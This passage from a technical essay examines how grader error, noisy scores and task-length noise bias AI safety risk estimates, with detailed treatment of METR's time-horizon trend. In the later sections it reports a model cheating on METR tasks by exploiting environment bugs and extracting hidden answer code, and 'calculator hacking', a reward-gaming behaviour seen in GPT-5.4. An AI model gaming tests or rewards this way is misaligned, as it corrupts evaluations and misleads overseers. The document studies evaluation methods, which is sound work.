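If sensitivity and specificity are known, an analyst can solve the first formula for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed rate of 1.09%, this gives (0.0109 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

Analysts have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of outputs labelled by both people and the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a confidence interval that allows for error in both the test and the calibration sample. In simulations with 200 human labels, about 95% of these intervals contained the true value, as intended, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. The correction also works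 if the calibration sample and the test contain different shares of failures, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Evaluators can therefore seek out harmful examples for calibration instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up.

The correction works poorly when failures are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and people label 1,000 harmless outputs to measure the grader's specificity, which is 99%. They should find about 10 false alarms, but chance could easily make it 7 or 13. About 40% of the time they will find 11 or more, which makes the corrected failure rate negative. Measuring the true rate with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points would take about 140,000 labelled harmless outputs. People could get the same precision by labelling a random sample of about 11,000 outputs and counting the failures.

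Having people check the flags would take much less work. In the example, people who read all 1,089 flagged outputs would find the 90 real failures and report a rate of 0.09%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends a similar correction, based on the share of a judge's flags that are right. This correction cannot recover failures that the grader missed, so it would leave the blind grader's estimate of 1% unchanged.

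Zhang and colleagues point out that when the observed rate is zero, the correction formula gives zero or less, even though their reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. In their example with an observed rate of 10% and a sensitivity of about 0.2, the corrected rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending mainly on the specificity, which they had not measured.

The division becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, meaning the grader is barely better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when two models share a calibration sample. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, because the judge was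 much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Evaluators risk the same mistake if they calibrate a safety grader on an old model and reuse the figures for a new one. A new judge also needs its own calibration, since Messing's variance figures show that judges disagree a lot.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the grader's average error in the human-labelled sample from the observed rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A refined version, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's biology test, although by about 15 points. But with the 99%-specificity grader and a true rate of 0.1%, even the refined version would have a variance only about 7% lower than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

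Another approach keeps the estimated error rates within plausible bounds. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, set these bounds from the human labels and estimate the failure rate at the same time. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

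### Certifying that failures are rare

A developer may only need to show that the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, provide a test for this that starts by assuming the model fails too often. It first converts the limit into the rate that the grader would report at that limit:

converted limit = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × limit

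It then lowers this figure by 1.645 standard errors, so that a model at the limit has only about a 5% chance of passing. The standard error comes from three sources:

variance = C(1 − C)/n + limit² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − limit)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀

Here C is the converted limit, n is the number of outputs that only the grader has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration sample.

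If the grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity is calibrated on 100 harmful and 2,000 harmless outputs and grades 100,000 outputs, a 1% limit on the true failure rate converts to a flagged rate of 1.89%, and the pass mark is 1.52%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about 1.09% of its outputs flagged and passes. A model with a true rate of 0.8% has 1.71% flagged and usually fails, although its true rate is below the limit.

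For a limit of 0.1%, the pass mark drops to 0.72%. The grader would flag about 1% of outputs even from a model that never fails, so that model would usually be refused. Giving it an even chance of passing would take about 54,000 hand-labelled harmless outputs. By the zero-success calculation in the previous section, people could certify the model without a grader by labelling 2,995 outputs and finding no failures.

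Feng and colleagues tried the test on data sets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. It kept false certifications at about the intended 5%, and with a good judge it certified more of the safe models than a test using only a small human-labelled sample. One of their simulations used a failure rate limit of 25%, far above the rates that matter for catastrophic harm. They also warn that their approximations may be less precise for rare failures.

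When little is known about the grader, the test makes risk look too high because it fails to certify safe models. Comparing the observed failure rate directly with the limit can be much more dangerous. With the blind grader, a model that fails 4% of the time would have an observed failure rate of 0.8% and pass a limit of 1%.

### From a test to millions of uses

The simplest forecast multiplies the measured rate by the number of uses, so any grading error carries over in full. For a million uses and a true rate of 0.1%, the right forecast is 1,000 failures, but the observed rate of 1.09% gives 10,900. Forecasting extremely rare failures requires an almost perfect grader. If the true rate is one in ten million, the chance of any failure in a million uses is about 10%, but one false alarm per 100,000 outputs would be enough to make a failure look almost certain.

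A single average rate also hides large differences between queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query in a test draws out the harmful behaviour. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the highest such probability, p, among many more queries. Each time the number of queries grows by a given factor, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate it to the larger number of queries.

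For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

Grading errors can affect these forecasts. The table assumes that the highest true probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000, and extrapolates from those two points. It also assumes that each grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every query.

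| Queries | True highest probability | Grader with 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | Grader with 20% sensitivity, 100% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

With 99% specificity, the highest failure probability measured among 1,000 queries is eleven times too high, but the forecast for a million queries is about four times too low. False alarms raise every query's measured probability to about 1%, which hides how fast the highest probability grows with the number of queries. The forecast of total failures is still far too high, because the grader wrongly flags about 1% of all outputs. If the grader misreads some queries much more often than others, those queries will rank highest, and the forecast of the highest probability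 may also be too high.

Jones and colleagues avoided graders in most of their experiments by calculating the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model. This removes grading noise but may add systematic error, since a keyword can appear in a harmless warning or be missing from harmful instructions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) rely on a judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sample its outputs, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs fewer samples but does not correct the judge's errors.

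They also gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when the model gave only its single most likely answer. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 could produce most of that increase, because a request that drew only harmless answers would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. But for Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged answers to only 18% of the requests, so its false-alarm rate on that model was probably no more than about 2 in 100,000. This suggests that most of the increase for Llama was real, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals more often.

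Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings could change a query's probability of causing a failure by several orders of magnitude, so a test that uses only one wording can miss much of the risk. They use extreme-value theory to extend their estimates to queries outside the test.

Errors in estimating rare events can arise even without a judge. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that treating a model's internal activations as independent mainly leads to overestimates, and proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimates across many orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of severe responses across a defined set of prompts, but claims accuracy only in the range that direct sampling could check. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts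 up to 90,000 queries. Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so a forecast at that scale assumes the pattern continues far beyond the range they tested.

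## Trends in capability and forecasts of when a threshold is crossed

Developers and governments also need to know roughly when AI will first reach a threshold. Analysts usually forecast the date by extending a trend line fitted to the scores of earlier models. If the forecast date is too late, the risk will look lower than it is.

### The simple case

Release dates are exact, so all the noise is in the scores, which the line predicts. If true capability rises by g units a year, the fitted trend is on average:

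fitted trend = g + Cov(date, U) / Var(date)

The last term is zero as long as the noise is unrelated to the release date. The estimated trend is then right on average, because noise flattens a trend only when it is in the predictor, which here is the release date.

Noise still makes the trend imprecise. Suppose the true capability of the leading models in the running example rises by exactly 1 unit a year. An analyst tests nine of them, one per quarter over two years, as true capability rises from −2 to 0. At that pace, it will reach the threshold of 2 in another two years. The noise gives the fitted trend a standard error of 0.30 units a year.

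The analyst forecasts the crossing date by dividing the remaining distance to the threshold by the fitted trend. The forecast crossing is 1.3 years after the last model if the fitted trend is one standard error too steep, and 3.3 years after it if the trend is one standard error too flat. About half of such forecasts are too early and half too late, but because the forecast divides by the trend, the late ones miss by more, and the average forecast is about four months late.

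A plug-in forecast of harm at a fixed date, which treats the estimated trend as exact, is also too low. Harm rises exponentially with capability, so uncertainty about the trend raises the expected harm. Two years after the last model, the correct expected harm is about 2.6 times the plug-in estimate, if the analyst considered every trend equally likely beforehand.

### What breaks it

Tests are often least precise for the best models, which solve nearly every task. If the last three scores in the example had three times as much noise as the others, the estimated trend would still be right on average, but its standard error would more than double, to 0.66. Points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, so an ordinary fit relies heavily on the noisiest measurements. Giving those measurements less weight reduces the standard error.

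The problem is worse if the errors at the frontier tend to be in the same direction. If the last three scores were each 0.5 too high on average, the fitted trend would be 1.3 and the forecast crossing would be about ten months too early.

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models can make it too steep, since a record is partly luck. Suppose two equally capable models compete for the record in the first year and ten do in the third. Luck adds 0.33 units on average to the first record and 0.89 to the later one, so the trend is too steep by 0.28 units a year. If the number of competitors stays the same, luck raises every record by about the same amount. The slope is then about right, but the line is too high and the crossing date too early.

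### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known capability trend, using a method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they extended that trend to forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

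In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. On these, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Selecting record-setting models probably adds little bias here. METR counted 11 of the 14 models it re-estimated as state of the art, and it skipped some models because they were far from the frontier at release. Choosing models for their expected strength doesn't favour lucky scores the way choosing them by score does.

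METR fits a curve for each AI model, relating its probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the other figure that METR reports:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Both horizons come from the same curve, and the flatter it is, the further apart they are.

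Task lengths, unlike release dates, are noisy. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of people who finished a task, and if nobody finished it, a researcher estimates the length. In an analysis published in March 2026, METR found that 80% of single timings were within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of about 4. Averaging three timings would bring 80% of the results within a factor of about 1.8. But METR had timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the noise is greatest among the tasks that determine the best models' horizons.

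Task length is the predictor in each model's curve, so attenuation also occurs at this earlier stage. Noise in the task lengths flattens the curves, and the trend is then fitted to the horizons read from them.

#### Adding noise to remove it

METR's analysis estimates the effect of noise in the task lengths with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The existing noise can't be removed directly, so the method adds more, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise.

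In the running example, the fitted harm slope is 1.125 with the existing noise. Adding the same amount of noise variance again lowers it to 0.90, and adding it once more lowers it to 0.75. The analyst fits a curve to these values and extends it back to zero noise. The estimate depends on the choice of curve. The exact curve gives the true slope of 1.5, an exponential curve through the first two values gives 1.41, and a straight line through the same two gives 1.35.

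METR created 200 noisier copies of its task lengths at each level of added noise and refitted the horizons. It then fitted an exponential curve:

horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(kλ)

Here λ is the added noise variance as a multiple of the existing variance, and k is fitted to the simulations. Setting λ to −1 gives the estimate without noise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

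#### Why the two horizons move in opposite directions

METR's figures imply that removing the noise raised β from about 0.59 to 0.77. The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict for Opus 4.6:

| Task length | Standard fit | After removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 83% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 49% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The curves cross at about 100 minutes, where both predict a 76% success rate. The 80% horizon is shorter than that and the 50% horizon is much longer, so the flattened curve underestimates the 80% horizon and overestimates the 50% horizon.

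METR attributes this to errors in the recorded task lengths. The longest are probably overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data tend to be, so a model that solves a "20-hour" task may really have solved a 10-hour one. This raises the 50% horizon of a model near the top of the range. Some long tasks are also recorded as much shorter than they are. A model that fails one of these seems to have failed an easy task, which lowers its 80% horizon.

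Changing the curve's slope barely moves a weaker model's 50% horizon, because that horizon is in the middle of the range of task lengths. METR found little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, but 80% horizons were too low throughout.

An error in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, a penalty term in the fit made every curve slightly too flat, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Fixing the error cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

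Unexpected failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's success rate was higher in the altered data, but the fitted curve was steeper and so fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

#### How sure METR is

METR warns against relying on the exact SIMEX figures. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR roughly guesses that the correction should lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. It guesses that 80% horizons should rise by about 20%, with anything from 0 to 50% possible.

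A cruder check gave a smaller effect. METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

The correction also brought the estimates from different methods closer together. Before it, four ways of fitting the curve gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of between about 8 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours. Afterwards, the estimates ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. The lowest original estimate came from the method that gives all AI models the same β. It changed by only 6%, probably because data from many other models constrain the slope. This method also predicted unseen results better than any other METR tried. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) likewise found that it beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures, although their own new statistical models did better. This agreement between methods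 after the correction makes the lower horizon more believable than a single SIMEX result would.

METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than noise in task lengths, often shifting horizon estimates by a factor of two in either direction. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them. Removing the noise cut it by about as much.

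### What the correction does to a forecast

A 36% cut in the 50% horizon is about 0.65 of a doubling, since log₂(11.98 ÷ 7.63) ≈ 0.65. If the trend keeps its slope and only its level falls, the 50% horizon crosses every future threshold 0.65 doubling times later. That delay is 58 days if the doubling time is 89 days, and 85 days if it is 131. A 60% cut, the largest METR considers plausible, would delay crossings by four to six months. For the 80% horizon, the 9% rise makes crossings 11 to 16 days earlier.

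But noise probably changes the trend's slope. If it raises the newest 50% horizons but not the older ones, ignoring it should make the recent trend too steep, though METR does not draw this conclusion. For example, suppose that nine leading models came out at equal intervals over two years, and that noise raised only the last two horizons, by 0.65 of a doubling each. If the fitted doubling time was 89 days, the correct one would be about 96 days.

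A projection from Opus 4.6 at the uncorrected pace puts a horizon of one working month 338 days away. With the corrected horizon and pace, it is about 428 days away. Ignoring the noise therefore makes the forecast crossing date about three months too early and the risk estimate too high. Estimates of the 80% horizon were too low for models of all ages, so their trend should be nearly right and the crossing dates based on them slightly too late.

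Other checks also suggest that the effect on the trend is small. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to include the uncertainty in human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

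The reanalysis also found that horizons rose by 28 to 47% when it counted the attempts of people who gave up or failed, which METR ignores. A failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. If this correction multiplies with METR's, it would offset at least half, and possibly most, of the 0.65-doubling cut for Opus 4.6. But according to a note for METR by one of the original paper's main authors, METR left those attempts out because people also fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

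Errors that grow with task length are harder to dismiss. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, recent horizons too low and the true trend steeper than it looks. More generally, Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that misjudging the lengths of long tasks in either direction would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. According to the METR note, however, task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so such errors barely affect the long-run doubling time. These claims can both be right because the same error matters more over a shorter period. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so an error of one doubling changes the long-run growth rate by about 8%. In a single year with four doublings, it changes that year's rate by a quarter.

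A new set of tasks can change the trend more than any of these corrections. When METR enlarged its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, that difference moves the one-month crossing by more than four months. (The two sets of models overlapped but were not identical.)

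Forecasters have already used the recent period of steep growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the enlarged task set, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It treats this pace as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be close, with a median forecast of three years, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), while noting that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Given that interval, Lee argues in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.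 The noise correction supports some of Lee's caution, but it removes less than one doubling from a trend that spans many doublings.

### Whether the data can show the shape of the trend

All these dates assume exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, fitted four kinds of growth to METR's data and found that they described the past about equally well. Their forecasts were very different:

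| Growth in the 50% horizon | Reaches one month (95% interval) | Reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

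The fourth kind, a curve that levels off, almost never reached either horizon. The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the other shapes would probably fit the early years badly. He expected exponential growth and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. When the post's author added the older data, the four fits remained about equally good, although none fitted a kink in the trend well. METR defends the exponential in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current figures, because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off, since horizon growth has shown no sign of slowing. But a good fit up to March 2025 does not show whether growth has accelerated since.

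If noise raises only the newest horizon estimates, steady exponential growth will look as if it is accelerating, and an analyst will prefer a curve that gives earlier dates. The effect on the table is probably small, because the data stopped at GPT-5.2 in December 2025, before Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to think some of the acceleration is real. In their analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, the horizons overstate how much ability AI gained in 2023 and 2024, when leading models were moving through the two-to-30-minute range, and the later gains are larger by comparison. They do not dispute the exponential growth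 in METR's plot.

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken noise for real differences in difficulty, since it pooled timed tasks with tasks whose lengths were only estimates. A task that seems unusually hard for its length may just have a bad estimate. If Barry is right, ignoring noise here makes horizons too short and risk estimates too low. In the exponential model, switching between the two definitions of an 80% horizon moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 20 months.

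The shape of future growth affects forecasts far more than the noise correction does. In an AI Futures Project forecasting model cited in the METR note, changing how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Evidence from inside AI companies might narrow this range. In November 2026 METR published a study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR claimed that progress there might be twice as fast with AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

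### When the scoring rule matters more than the noise

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
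|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard interval spans three doublings. The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 13 to 20 months of progress at doubling times of 89 to 131 days. This gap comes from a decision about what counts as success, so rerunning the test would not close it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it is not a neutral compromise.

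METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This is an informal version of shrinking a score towards a trend forecast, and it seems reasonable for judging one model. But an analyst who sets aside surprising results because they don't fit the trend can't then use the remaining results as evidence that the trend has held.

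Since May 2026, METR's page of current figures has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should put the best models back in the middle of the range, where noise in task lengths has little effect on the 50% horizon. But longer tasks are harder to time, so METR may have to estimate the lengths of more of them. Open-ended tasks also add noise from graders. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of the results useful.

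## Which direction dominates when the errors are combined

Most risk estimates contain several errors, and some offset each other. The table lists the main ways that ignoring evaluation noise can bias an estimate. The bias sizes come from the running example, except in the rows on 30 failed trials and the automated grader, which use numbers from those cases.

| What the analyst does | Direction of the risk estimate | Size | What reverses it |
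|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a harm slope to noisy scores | Too low for strong models | 2.1 times at a capability of 2 | Noise related to harm, for example through a shared judge |
| Enters a high score into an elicited mapping as if it were exact | Too high | 1.6 times at a score of 2 | A low score, a stronger comparison group or a very steep harm slope |
| Shrinks the score but ignores the remaining uncertainty | Too low | 1.3 times at a score of 2 | Harm that levels off as capability rises |
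| Counts the models that score above a threshold | Too high | 1.8 times | A group in which most models are past the threshold |
| Treats a narrow pass as proof of safety | Too low | 0% instead of 10% at a score of 1.8 | A score just above the threshold (100% instead of 24% at 2.2) |
| Reports the best of ten scores | Too high | 3.8 times at a capability of 1 | Luck that an attacker can also get by retrying |
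| Reads 30 failed trials as a success rate of zero | Too low | 0% instead of about 3%, if every rate was equally likely beforehand | Using the 9.5% upper limit as the best guess |
| Grades rare failures with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | Too high | 11 times at a true rate of 0.1% | A true rate above 9.1%, or a grader that misses most failures |
| Extrapolates a trend in noisy scores | Too low, because the average forecast date is too late | About four months | Noise that raises the newest scores most |

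Counting the rows doesn't show which direction dominates, because a single analysis involves only a few of them and the sizes vary widely.

### What decides the direction for a single score

When an analyst enters a score into an elicited mapping, the plug-in formula gives the error:

log(plug-in ÷ correct) = b(1 − r) × (W − m − b × Var(X)/2)

Here b is the harm slope, r the reliability, W the score and m the comparison group's mean. The table starts from the running example and changes one input at a time.

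| Input changed | Plug-in estimate ÷ correct estimate |
|---|---|
| None (score 2, mean 0, slope 1.5, reliability 0.75) | 1.6 |
| Reliability 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Reliability 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Score 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Comparison-group mean 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Harm slope 3 | 1.5 |
| Harm slope 4 | 1.0 |
| Harm slope 5 | 0.54 |

As before, reliability changes only the size of the error, not its direction.

A steeper harm slope magnifies the luck in a high score, which pushes the plug-in estimate up. It also gives more weight to the chance that the model is better than expected, and leaving out that chance pushes the plug-in estimate down. The second effect grows with the square of the slope, so it eventually outweighs the first. For a score of 2, the overestimate peaks at 1.65 times the correct value when the slope is 2 and disappears when the slope is 4.

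A slope of 5 means that harm rises about 148-fold per unit of capability. That seems far too steep among similar leading models, where one unit might be 3.5 percentage points on a test. It is more plausible among all models of the past few years, where one unit might be 15 points. But reliability in that wider group would be about 0.98, so the plug-in estimate would be only 5% too low. In practice, then, a very steep slope probably won't make the estimate much too low, unless judges or prompt wording add a lot of noise. The choice of comparison group is more likely to determine whether the estimate is too low or too high.

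### Four complete procedures

The table below covers four procedures. In the first, an analyst fits a slope to older models' scores and applies it to a new model that scored 2 on a careful test (reliability 0.9). In the second, experts supply the correct slope and the analyst enters a score of 2 from an ordinary test. The third is a pass-or-fail decision, shown for two scores, and the fourth is a failure rate from the automated grader. The last two columns use different comparison groups.

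| Procedure | Result | Correct, all earlier models | Correct, rough trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope, careful test (harm multiplier) | 9.5 | 16.7 | 20.9 |
| Elicited mapping, one high score (harm multiplier) | 20.1 | 12.6 | 22.1 |
| Pass at a score of 1.8 (chance of being over the threshold) | 0% | 10% | 29% |
| Fail at a score of 2.2 (chance of being over the threshold) | 100% | 24% | 52% |
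| Automated grader (failure rate) | 1.09% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The fitted slope makes risk estimates too low by a factor of 1.8 or 2.2, depending on the comparison group. Careful testing makes this error worse because it removes luck that would have offset the flat slope. With the elicited mapping, the direction of the error depends on the comparison group. For the pass or fail decision, it depends on which side of the threshold the score falls.

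A developer makes a bigger mistake by assuming that models that pass do no harm, and this mistake has little to do with noise. In the running example, models that score below 2 account for about 67% of the group's expected harm, compared with 69% if scores were exact. Each of these models does less harm than one above the threshold, but there are far more of them.

The grader causes the largest error, which can outweigh the others when an estimate combines several procedures. Suppose a developer multiplies the harm a model could do by the share of requests on which its safeguards fail. With the fitted slope and the grader above, the product is about 6 times too high, although the slope alone makes it too low. If the developer instead uses the elicited mapping and a grader that catches only 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, the product is about 3 times too low, even though the mapping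 alone makes it too high.

### When correcting one error makes things worse

Suppose a new model from the old group scores 2 on the ordinary test. Its correct harm multiplier is 12.6. The analyst can correct the slope, the score, both or neither:

| Slope | Score | Harm multiplier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted (1.125) | Raw (2) | 9.5 | 1.3 times too low |
| Corrected (1.5) | Raw (2) | 20.1 | 1.6 times too high |
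| Fitted (1.125) | Shrunk (1.5) | 5.4 | 2.3 times too low |
| Corrected (1.5) | Shrunk (1.5) | 9.5 | 1.3 times too low |

Correcting only one of the two errors makes the estimate worse, and correcting both leaves it unchanged. The remaining gap comes from uncertainty about the model's capability, which the analyst has to add separately.

The error from noise can also cancel out a systematic error. If evaluators failed to draw out 0.31 units of the model's ability, the plug-in estimate of 20.1 would be exactly right. An analyst who then corrected for the noise but not for the missing ability would get an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.6.

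Improving a test can also make risk estimates too high. Suppose there is no noise, but poor tools shrink the differences between older models' scores by a fifth. The fitted slope becomes 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875, which predicts correctly from scores obtained with the same poor tools. If the developer then tests a new model with good tools and it scores 2, the old slope gives a multiplier of 42.5 when the correct one is 20.1.

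OpenAI found errors that partly cancel in real data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The forecasts had two sources of error: the conversations came from an earlier period, and the test environment didn't exactly reproduce the real one, especially when the model used tools. For some kinds of misbehaviour, one error raised the forecast while the other lowered it.

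The errors did not always cancel. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, per 100,000 replies and then observed 35.2, 21 times as many. The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

### Systematic errors that make risk look too low

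To compare systematic errors with noise, suppose one unit of capability equals 15 percentage points on a test. A standard error of 2 percentage points then makes the plug-in estimate only about 4% too high at a capability score of 2.

Under-elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability, can have a much larger effect than that. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six leading models far more text to work with than evaluators usually allow, along with repeated chances to submit an answer. Moving from the usual budget to the larger one raised scores by an average of 11.7 points on the mathematics test FrontierMath and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The gain was at most 1.3 points on two software tests and a medical one.

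In the example, a 12-point shortfall equals 0.8 units and makes the harm estimate too low by a factor of 3.3. But the gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. A model also got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later changed its answer. An attacker can benefit from a correct answer among several only if they can tell which one works.

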